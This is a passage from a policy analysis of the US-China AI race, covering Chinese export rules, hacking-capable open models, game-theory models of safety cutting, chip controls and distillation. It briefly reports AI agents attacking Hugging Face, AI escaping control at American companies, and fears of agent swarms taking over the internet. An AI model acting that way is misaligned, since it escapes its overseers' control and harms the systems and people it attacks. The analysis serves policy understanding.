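ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found that no released Chinese model was known to have reached the first threshold, while four, including Kimi K3, had exceeded the second. GLM-5.3 would fall below both despite its hacking ability, because it has only about 744 billion parameters. A similar model might still need a licence because of its ranking, or under a separate entry for AI that finds software flaws.

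The controls would do little to stop open releases. They exempt technology that is already public, including the weights of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which ChinaTalk notes gives companies a reason to rush out new models before the rules take effect. After that, open releases of restricted technology could receive "automatic" licences. Colville reports that officials implied approval would be immediate, although the similar process for importing goods usually takes ten working days. He thinks the priority is to monitor open releases, but that the ministries could later use the licensing process to delay or block them.

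The commerce ministry says its aims are to prevent misuse by "non-state actors or malicious entities" and to keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The ban on attack tools fits that explanation, as does the package's ban on exporting techniques for making pathogens more dangerous. But The Indian Express' *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall* argues that the package as a whole makes more sense as a source of leverage. It also covers chip design and the software that links large groups of chips, which pose no direct risk of misuse. Foreigners would need a licence to run a restricted model on their own servers, but could keep using it through a Chinese company's API, which would leave them dependent on that company.

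The package probably serves both aims, though most of the items on the list are probably meant to gain an advantage. For catastrophic risk, its weak point is the automatic licence, which officials grant whether or not anyone has tested the model for dangerous abilities.

### How much danger the models add

A new open model adds risk if it lets attackers do things they couldn't do with older open models, poorly protected closed models or ordinary hacking tools. GLM-5.3 was a real step up by that standard, because it completed more than three times as many attack-building tasks as GLM-5.2, which Zhipu had published two months earlier.

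But test scores probably overstate what most criminals can do. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios in June that much of the AI-written attack code found in real use was not very good. Webster says Anthropic's Mythos Preview found so many flaws partly because skilled experts with enormous computing resources were using it. Hardware is also a barrier. Cornelißen says GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 GB of memory to run, far more than an ordinary computer has. A Zhipu engineer told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights changes little for China's security, because only the United States has the computing power to threaten China, and the Americans already have better models.

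The engineer's argument may hold for attacks on a whole country, but criminals can rent servers and choose easier targets. The South Korean bank hack, which relied mainly on a DeepSeek model, may have been the work of one person, but it was data theft, which is far less serious than mass death. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but they warned against treating this as evidence of safety.

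The time defenders have to prepare also matters. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, it gave trusted organisations access so they could find and repair flaws in their own systems. They had until late August before anyone could download GLM-5.3, which was still weaker at building attacks. Attackers can't use the new model to exploit flaws that were repaired in those months. Current estimates put the best American models four to eight months ahead, which is enough time to repair widely used software but often not enough for every hospital or power company to install the repairs. Webster notes that American companies keep even their older models closed while Chinese companies share what seem to be their best, so defenders could have considerably more time if Chinese companies waited longer to release them.

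A few months would help much less against a biological weapon. Engineers can fix a program in days, but developing a vaccine and giving it to most of the world's people takes far longer. If an American developer discovered first that a model could help make such a weapon, and warned everyone, Chinese developers would still have to test their own models for that ability before uploading the weights. Their published safety results so far give little assurance that they would.

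## Is there a race, and does it add to the danger?

The clearest race is between American companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people. Chinese developers are following them, but the Chinese government's plans are mostly about getting AI into factories, hospitals and offices. US officials talk constantly about winning, though their idea of what winning means has changed. A race can add to the danger even if neither government planned one, because people who fear losing have a reason to skip safety work.

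### What Beijing is aiming for

China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI Plus initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It aims to spread AI across industries, as the Internet Plus initiative of 2015 did with the internet, and its most urgent goals are to boost the economy and cope with demographic change. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Sheehan describes a pattern in which officials first control what a new technology lets people say, then harness it for the economy, and later deal with its social side effects. With AI, the control phase ran from 2021 to 2023, and AI Plus belongs to the harnessing phase.

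The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions general AI, but only promises to "explore development paths" for it. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and to electricity, which a country can benefit from enormously without having been the first to generate it.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the researcher Kristy Loke went further in their 2025 Wire China article, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon and thought current methods probably wouldn't be enough to reach it. They also saw no sign of a huge state investment in AGI. Such a project would need to pool the country's computing power, and a year later Transformer found no concerted effort to do so.

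Beijing has even kept its companies from buying American chips. In May 2026, the American think tank CSIS wrote in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* that Washington had reportedly licensed some sales of H200 chips to China, but that none had reportedly arrived because the Communist Party restricted purchases. Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China on President Biden's National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that Chinese regulators worry that buying the chips would give the United States leverage. A government that expected AGI within two years, and thought the winner would take everything, would probably have let its companies buy the chips. But a government preparing for a long contest would also have reason to refuse them, since that gives Chinese chipmakers more customers.

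The evidence that China is racing comes mainly from its laboratories. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of conversations at the Shanghai AI conference in July, reports that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and is moving towards models that handle more than text, which it considers a prerequisite for AGI. Chinese laboratories generally define AGI as a system "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. A system that could do most human work might be about as dangerous as the superintelligence American companies are trying to build, even though it sounds more modest.

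A shortage of money and advanced chips holds these laboratories back. By May 2026 Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including its stock market flotation, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. People in the industry told Graylin that chips from Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, were roughly two generations behind the best. Chinese companies therefore still train their leading models largely on advanced foreign hardware, which they use through partners abroad. These limits help explain why Chinese developers are behind, but they aren't evidence that the developers are content to stay behind.

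Beijing's aims may also be changing. Anthropic's Mythos Preview gave officials a reason to reconsider what advanced AI can do. By May 2026 Sheehan had heard contradictory accounts of their reaction. Some officials apparently saw just another cybersecurity problem, while others seemed shaken.

### What Washington is aiming for

Under Biden, important officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. According to Transformer, this belief led to much of the policy of slowing China down. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to acquire AGI before anyone else.

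Several of President Trump's advisers rejected the premise. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong." David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that winning meant the world would run on American technology. Phenomenal World (2025) describes the resulting policy as an effort to export American chips, data storage and models as a package. That goal has more in common with China's AI Plus initiative than with a race to AGI, since both governments want as many people as possible to use their country's AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) takes the repeated loosening of American chip controls as a sign that Washington hasn't consistently been racing either.

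According to Gewirtz, senior officials in Washington had openly mocked AI safety and said they would focus on winning, but they too took the subject more seriously once they saw what the Mythos model could do. CSIS thinks both governments now want the best commercial models but fear that those models will create security threats they can't manage.

American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AGI. The historian Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled AI races", one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. If the companies are mainly racing each other, American rules could slow them down without Beijing's agreement, though Chinese developers might then catch up.

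### Does talk of a race create one?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the risks of race rhetoric from the risks of an actual race. They warned that people could cut corners on safety and that conflict could become more likely. They also thought the rhetoric reflected real changes, such as companies competing for a small number of researchers and China announcing that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

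Ó hÉigeartaigh has since become more critical. In a chapter called "The most dangerous fiction", quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he concludes that "US-associated actors" have almost entirely constructed the story that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance. Transformer's history of the idea, which draws on a paper he co-wrote, reports that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later decided this was just a sales pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website which warned that a Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". In its comments on Trump's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to argue for looser copyright rules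 on training data.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls this kind of reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a state minimizes rules on its own developers so they can outrun an adversary. It finds the argument in both countries, although its evidence is mostly American. The rhetoric may also weaken the position of people in China who want stricter safety rules. Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, was at a meeting in Shanghai when Trump's plan came out in the summer of 2025. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, which says the United States is in a race for global dominance, made life very hard for those in China arguing for guardrails.

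There is plenty of evidence that the rivalry is real, although Altman's account of a secret Chinese project proves little about what China is doing nine years later. CSIS notes that three large American developers have reported attempts to distil their models. Chinese state hackers have entered American energy, water and communications networks. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that China-linked hackers had targeted 30 organisations in a spying campaign run largely autonomously by AI. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which American controls lead China to look for leverage of its own. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that competition is inevitable for now.

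The main disagreement is over whether the winner would gain a lasting advantage. A sceptic published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if an American company builds superintelligence. On this view, the winner's lead would not last and coming second would be tolerable. How bad it is to come second matters a great deal for safety.

### Why racing teams cut safety

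*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

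A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, while at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The researchers then look for a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own, so each of the *n* teams has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and it gains *s* × *e* from each extra win. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster whenever the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/*n*. Gain and loss balance at *s* = µ/(*en*), or at total safety if that number is above 1. The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if safety is total.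 It rises with enmity and the number of teams, and falls as capability matters more relative to risk-taking.

The results below come from the model's formulas with µ = 2, so capability can vary by twice as much as a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams, *e* = 1 | Risk with two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Risk with five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
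| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous in this model. The danger is never greater when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, than when they know only their own or everyone's. A team that knows only its own capability will gamble if it is weak. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team bases its safety level on its lead over the second team, so it takes more risk in a close race. Knowing everyone's capability can still be safer than knowing only one's own if enmity is low and capability matters little. Extra teams can also reduce the danger in one case, when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, because a weak, reckless team is then less likely to win.

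Anthropic's policy of pausing for safety only if it has a significant lead resembles the model's public-information case. OpenAI's training pause after the attack on Hugging Face fits the model less well, because competitors were close behind. Embarrassment and outside pressure, which the model leaves out, may sometimes outweigh the fear of losing the race.

The model is about knowing how capable a rival is, so it doesn't imply that the United States and China should withhold safety information from each other. Sheehan worries that neither country knows how careful the other is.

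### When does haste pay?

A smaller game with invented numbers shows why that matters. Two sides each choose to be careful or hasty. The chance of catastrophe is 5% if both are careful and 30% otherwise. If they make the same choice, they are equally likely to win, but a hasty side beats a careful one 90% of the time. Each side values winning at 1, catastrophe at 0 and a rival's win at *v*, which corresponds to 1 − *e* in the earlier model.

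| Your choice | Rival's choice | Your expected result | If *v* = 0 | If *v* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 0.95 × (0.5 + 0.5*v*) | 0.475 | 0.713 |
| Hasty | Careful | 0.7 × (0.9 + 0.1*v*) | 0.63 | 0.665 |
| Careful | Hasty | 0.7 × (0.1 + 0.9*v*) | 0.07 | 0.385 |
| Hasty | Hasty | 0.7 × (0.5 + 0.5*v*) | 0.35 | 0.525 |

If *v* is 0, each side does better by being hasty, whatever its rival does. It gets 0.63 instead of 0.475 if the rival is careful, and 0.35 instead of 0.07 if the rival is hasty. Both sides therefore choose haste and get 0.35 each, although each would get 0.475 if both were careful.

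If *v* is 0.5, each side does best by matching the other's care or haste. Mutual care is stable whenever *v* is above about 0.38, but mutual haste is also stable for any *v* below 1. Between those values, the outcome depends on what the two sides expect of each other. At *v* = 0.5, a side should be careful only if it is at least 75% confident that its rival will be, while at *v* = 0.8, 25% confidence is enough.

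A false belief about the rival can therefore start a race. If Washington wrongly decided that Beijing had abandoned safety, it could have good reason to hurry, and Beijing would then have good reason to do the same. Evidence of careful testing could prevent this, but only if each side thinks it could tolerate the other's victory. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* considers the possibility that Beijing expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, which would put its *v* close to 0. According to IAPS, the loss depends on the size of the gap between the two countries' AI, and China is unlikely to lose its power if its AI always remains nearly as good as America's.

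### What the models leave out

The numbers in the game are fixed, but people disagree about how dangerous haste is. If the chance of catastrophe from haste were above about 47%, mutual care would be stable even at *v* = 0, because a hasty side would too rarely survive to benefit from winning. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes the related argument that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race for it would greatly increase the risks of war and loss of control, and would undermine liberal democracy. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) likewise argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish country. These arguments can restrain only leaders who believe them, and Rendall and colleagues think many policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

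The game also assumes, probably too pessimistically, that one side's care does nothing for safety if the other is hasty. If the risk were 50% when both were hasty and 30% when only one was, a side with *v* above about 0.47 would do better to stay careful even against a hasty rival.

Companies, rather than either government, make most of the decisions about safety, and they also compete with others in their own country. An agreement between Trump and Xi would do little for safety if it left OpenAI and Anthropic as afraid of losing to each other as before. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a newer model of rival firms, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, in which the outcome may depend as much on economics as on technology.

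Both models have a single winner, which may also be wrong. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* points out that the most popular model among users of Cursor, a programming tool, changed nearly every month in 2025. That is today's market, and a system that could rapidly improve itself might not follow the same pattern. But if leads stay short, losing one is less of a disaster.

The most serious omission is war. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on years of running Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of AI. Players often did strong safety work and still failed, because a country that was behind started a conflict to keep its rival from becoming permanently dominant. They usually portrayed China as at least as diligent about safety as the United States. Role-play is better evidence of what the players expect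 than of what governments would do. Still, the games suggest that a race would remain dangerous even if the AI were safe, if the country that was behind expected to lose everything.

### The pressure on armed forces

Generals can feel pressure to hurry even if they don't believe in AGI, because a modest gain in speed may help in battle. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the military to put AI into various systems and said that "speed wins". In a remark quoted by Lawfare, he openly accepted the trade-off that Armstrong and colleagues had modelled, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

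Some American companies have encouraged this. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, cited the threat from China when they lobbied for a larger Pentagon AI budget. The Pentagon's request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts. China also mixes commercial and military AI, so Beijing's interest in economic uses of AI isn't evidence that its army is holding back. According to CSIS, Chinese-linked firms reportedly used AI and public information to sell details of American troop movements during the 2026 war with Iran.

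Rendall and colleagues fear that a race could lead a weaker nuclear power to let AI decide when to launch. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating such decisions. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so two countries could go to war, each expecting to win.

They also discuss the fear that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, allowing a disarming first strike. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could prevent this, even against superintelligence. But a government that wrongly believed its nuclear weapons were vulnerable might be quicker to use them. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States or China would readily attack the other's data centres, because both have nuclear weapons. They think the danger would be greatest if one side could see that the other's AI had begun to improve itself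 very quickly.

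## Would the world be safer if America led, or if China did?

An American lead would probably be safer than a Chinese one, mainly because outsiders learn more about what goes wrong in American labs and because American companies keep the weights of their best models private. But a lead makes catastrophe less likely only if the leading country uses the time to be careful, and most estimates put the American lead at only four to nine months.

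### The case for an American lead

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, makes a detailed case for an American lead by describing two ways the next two years could go. In the first, Washington tightens its chip controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. If an American company then makes an advance as large as Mythos Preview, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the second, Washington does nothing more and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Chinese military hackers get further into critical infrastructure around the world, and cheap Chinese AI spreads through poorer countries.

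The argument behind the scenarios runs roughly as follows:

1. AI powerful enough to change the balance of power between countries will probably exist by 2028.
2. Only the United States and China have well-funded, talented laboratories trying to build it, so one of them will have it first.
3. If the two are neck and neck, companies will rush out models without enough testing and governments will hesitate to regulate. A comfortable lead relieves that pressure.
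4. A country that is well ahead can get more out of its rival in negotiations, including negotiations on safety.
5. The Chinese Communist Party would use the best AI for repression and military advantage, so elected governments should have it instead.
6. Washington can preserve the American lead, because American and allied companies make the best chips.

Anthropic concludes that the United States should get well ahead of China in AI and stay there. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies to sell models, so it would profit from this policy. Its main example is reasonable, though. If a Chinese company had built Mythos Preview first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access to a system that finds software flaws and combines them into attacks by itself.

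In September, Anthropic's chief executive published an essay that seems to point the other way. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. He thought an extra year or two before AI becomes critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk. But he also wanted democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. The two texts are compatible because the first is about gaining time and the second is about using it.

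People who fear an authoritarian state having the best AI mostly fear tyranny. A dictatorship that used AI to watch everyone would be terrible, but it would not be an AI catastrophe as long as people controlled the AI and it did not kill on a huge scale. The claims about time and bargaining power matter more to the risk of catastrophe.

### How large is the lead?

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, as saying the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China". Researchers give similar estimates, but they aren't all measuring the same thing.

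Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index. In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months, or 8 points on the index, behind the best closed ones. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored about 152 in April and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro about 159, though their uncertainty ranges overlap. The difference between open and closed models gives only a rough idea of the gap between the US and China, because some Chinese companies also have closed models.

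In July UK AISI tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2 only on hacking. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, it did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. During most of 2025 the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. It warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities or assuming that open models would soon match the jump Mythos Preview had made in April. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking. The two groups used different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap has grown again.

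All these figures may understate the American lead, because they count from the day a model comes out, and American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the lead for this reason. Public tests may also overstate how good open models are. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap was almost twice as large on private tests. Private tests may exaggerate the gap, though, because testers often run Chinese models through outside companies whose versions can perform worse.

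If American developers slowed down while Chinese developers carried on as before, the extra time the Americans gained for caution before China drew level would equal the lead they started with, however sharply they slowed. With an eight-month lead, they could stop completely for eight months. If they worked at half speed instead, China would draw level after 16 months. The Americans would have made eight months' worth of progress in that time, so they would again have gained eight months.

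If an American slowdown also slows China, the time gained is *L*/(1 − *k*), where *L* is America's lead and *k* is the share of the slowdown that carries over to China. Nobody has measured *k*, but if it were a half, the time gained would be twice the lead.

| Source | What it compares | Lead, and time gained if China doesn't slow (months) | Time gained if *k* = 0.5 (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open and closed models, overall | 4 | 8 |
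| UK AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 4–7 | 8–14 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and the best closed models, hacking | 6–7 | 12–14 |
| CAISI | Best American and Chinese models, overall | About 8 | About 16 |
| Anthropic | Its goal for 2028 | 12–24 | 24–48 |

Amodei's extra year or two is therefore longer than any measured lead. Without an agreement, the United States could gain that much time and stay ahead only if Chinese developers also slowed down.

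### How much does China depend on American AI?

ChinaTalk thinks they would slow down. It relies on an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how AI has improved with computing power in the past, that should put American models about 13 months ahead. IFP thinks Chinese developers close half of that gap by distilling American models.

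This reasoning also suggests how far safety measures would set American developers back. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months, which is all they would lose by giving up half their computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the effect of concrete safety demands on the race at perhaps 1–2%. If that means 2% of computing power, the delay is about three days. These figures assume that the past relationship will hold, which it may not once AI does much of the research itself, but they make it hard to argue that ordinary safety testing would give China the lead.

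ChinaTalk compares China to a cyclist who faces less wind by riding close behind another. Besides distilling models, Chinese developers can copy techniques that have already worked, buy training data after the price has fallen, and pick up ideas from American researchers. If American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change. But delaying a release doesn't slow training or make tests inside a company safer.

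In September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of American models through distillation. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused Washington of seeking a monopoly, the American public broadcaster KPBS reported. The ministry is right that the method is common, since developers use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. The American agencies object to copying someone else's model without permission, through thousands of fake accounts.

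Anthropic, which accuses Alibaba of copying its Claude models, says Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with them in three months. IFP had little evidence for estimating how much such copying helps. Anthropic also wants Congress to clarify that these practices are illegal, which suggests the law is currently unclear.

American companies have started hiding their models' full reasoning to make the models harder to copy. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data that copiers collect by 90–99%. ChinaTalk doubts that it will be enough, because resellers in China still offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and copiers can still see what a model does when it writes code. If the defences work, and IFP is right about how much distillation helps, Chinese models should fall noticeably further behind in 2027.

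### How chip controls are meant to preserve the lead

Chhabra, who testified to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the most significant factor that the US government can control. The United States and the Netherlands stop the Dutch company ASML from selling China its most advanced chipmaking machines. American rules also ban selling China the best finished chips and the fast memory that AI chips need.

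The effect on Chinese manufacturing is large. 80,000 Hours says the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. An analysis cited by Anthropic projects that Huawei will produce 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips this year contain Chinese-made memory, and the rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

Chinese companies have made up for much of this with American chips. In 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that are normally used for games and design and fall just under the legal limits. Smugglers have brought in better chips, in one case by replacing the Nvidia labels with those of an invented brand. But the main method has been to rent chips abroad. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with a suitcase holding 15 hard drives of training data. They had rented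 about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with a finished model. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027.

Chinese customers could rent chips abroad because the rules covered the sale of chips but did not clearly cover their remote use. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the Commerce Department in 2023 banned exports to other countries "for an entity" based in China, but did not say whether this included a data centre abroad with Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became among the largest importers of AI chips.

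On 16 November 2026 the department released a rule against this. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese company more than a certain amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If the servers in Malaysia had eight such chips each, which is common, the engineers would have exceeded the limit three times over. The rule also requires licences for many chip exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers chips used to train models for Chinese companies,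 so a Chinese developer can't avoid it by paying a foreign firm to do the training.

It is too early to know whether this will work. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Chinese companies might split their work among unconnected data centres that each stay under the limit, or hide behind intermediaries, although suppliers must now identify their customers. The rule may also be challenged in court. The department used to advise that renting out computing power was not subject to export controls, and it had pressed Congress for a law giving it the authority to control such rentals. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports disagreement within the government over whether to issue the rule, which the department said was written at the direction of the Treasury and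 the National Security Council.

### Do the controls slow China, or provoke it?

Chip export controls do seem to slow China where governments enforce them. When Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. Anthropic quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who said access to the restricted chips would make a "huge, really huge" difference. But NDTV says China has continuously narrowed the gap despite the restrictions, and UK AISI's figures on hacking up to July are consistent with that. The controls could still be slowing China, since it might be even closer without them. If IFP's estimates are right, distillation and the other ways of following American developers have offset about half of the disadvantage that the chip shortage would otherwise cause.

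China can retaliate by holding back rare earths, which American companies also need for missiles and drones. A truce between Trump and Xi has kept exports going. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told NDTV that this is why Washington "has to tread carefully", and that American data centres also depend on Chinese components. Trump's administration has so far not imposed sanctions on Chinese companies over distillation. American policy has also been inconsistent. Sacks said every month counted, but he pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad.

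The damage to trust is harder to measure. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a widely read post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, who says he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. He expects that if Anthropic led permanently, a few companies would own most resources and everyone else would have only weak AI. His complaint is about Anthropic's power in general, so chip controls can't explain all of it. He also feels caught in a race, as many American engineers probably could say too, and writes that if he worked more slowly, other companies' models would end his career anyway.

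### Objections to the lead

Critics doubt that a leading country would slow down, and Anthropic's May paper doesn't reassure them. It proposes to tighten chip controls, stop distillation and export more American AI, but it doesn't say how much of the lead American developers should give up for safety, and in its good scenario the lead is still growing in 2028. Amodei's essay partly answers the critics. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, to check whether it keeps its commitments. But any limit on the speed of development belongs to his second step, which depends on other companies and on help from the government, because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Without that coordination, a national lead gives Anthropic little room to slow down if OpenAI is right behind.

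Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doesn't want the industry to set the pace of AI development. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, so a slowdown that kept companies in their current positions would suit it very well. Amodei does ask governments to force other companies to accept outside evaluators, so his proposal doesn't rely on goodwill alone. Still, Karpf's objection is a good reason for someone other than the leading company to set the pace.

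A second worry is that China would try to stop America from taking the lead. Katzke and Futerman argued that a race for superintelligence greatly increases the risk of war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described how such a conflict might start. They expect a country that sees its rival close to dominance through AI to sabotage the rival's projects, first by hacking and then, if that fails, by attacking data centres. They hope that fear of sabotage will deter both countries from seeking dominance.

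Anthropic replies that an overwhelming American advantage would deter aggression. That may be right once the advantage exists, but the dangerous period comes earlier, when China can see the gap opening and still has time to act. A lead of a few months probably wouldn't frighten Beijing into an attack, but a two-year lead that was still growing might, even though both countries have nuclear weapons and so a strong reason for restraint.

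In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in AI models turns into military domination when factories, energy, allies and engineers also decide who wins wars. If he is right, a Chinese lead would be less dangerous than Amodei thinks, and an American one less valuable. He also asks why, if AI does outweigh all those other factors, anyone should assume that the United States would still control it.

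That is the hardest objection for Amodei to answer, because he shares the fear behind it. An AI that escapes control is dangerous whoever built it, and the worst known escapes began at American companies. The best reply is that a lead was meant to give American developers a chance to stop and fix a problem without falling behind, not to make American AI safe by itself. Developers in second place may feel they don't have that chance. But this reply again raises the question of whether American developers would stop.

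Some people fear any country or company with so much power. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* notes that Amodei lists a "global totalitarian dictatorship" among the things AI could make possible, yet wants his company to help one side. The usual reply is that American leaders face elections, courts and a free press. These make it harder to abuse power and are a good reason to worry more about the Chinese Communist Party. But a government or company whose AI could do the work of an army and a police force would need fewer people to obey it. Anthropic makes this point about dictatorships, which have always depended on human enforcers, and it applies to democracies too.

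The lead may also give America less leverage in negotiations than Anthropic expects. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China will not agree to any slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They propose that Washington threaten to hold China back, which they call throttling, then drop the threat in exchange for a slowdown on both sides. Anthropic, by contrast, wants chip controls mainly to preserve the lead, and if Washington will never lift them, Beijing gets nothing in return for cooperating.

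### The case for a Chinese lead

There is a safety case for a Chinese lead, though it is hard to find anyone who makes it. China's government can have an app removed from app stores within days, as it did with Didi's. It could probably also order every Chinese laboratory to stop training a certain kind of model. If China were ahead, this power to end a domestic race would be an advantage, since American companies can't even agree among themselves to slow down without legal risk.

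Chinese officials also talk more about keeping AI under human control than the Trump administration does. TC260 has written about loss of control since 2024, and the AI Plus initiative doesn't aim for superintelligence. If China led, its most powerful models might come from companies under less pressure to build a machine that surpasses people at everything. But the heads of several Chinese laboratories want AGI and have been trying to catch up, and nobody knows what they would do if they were ahead.

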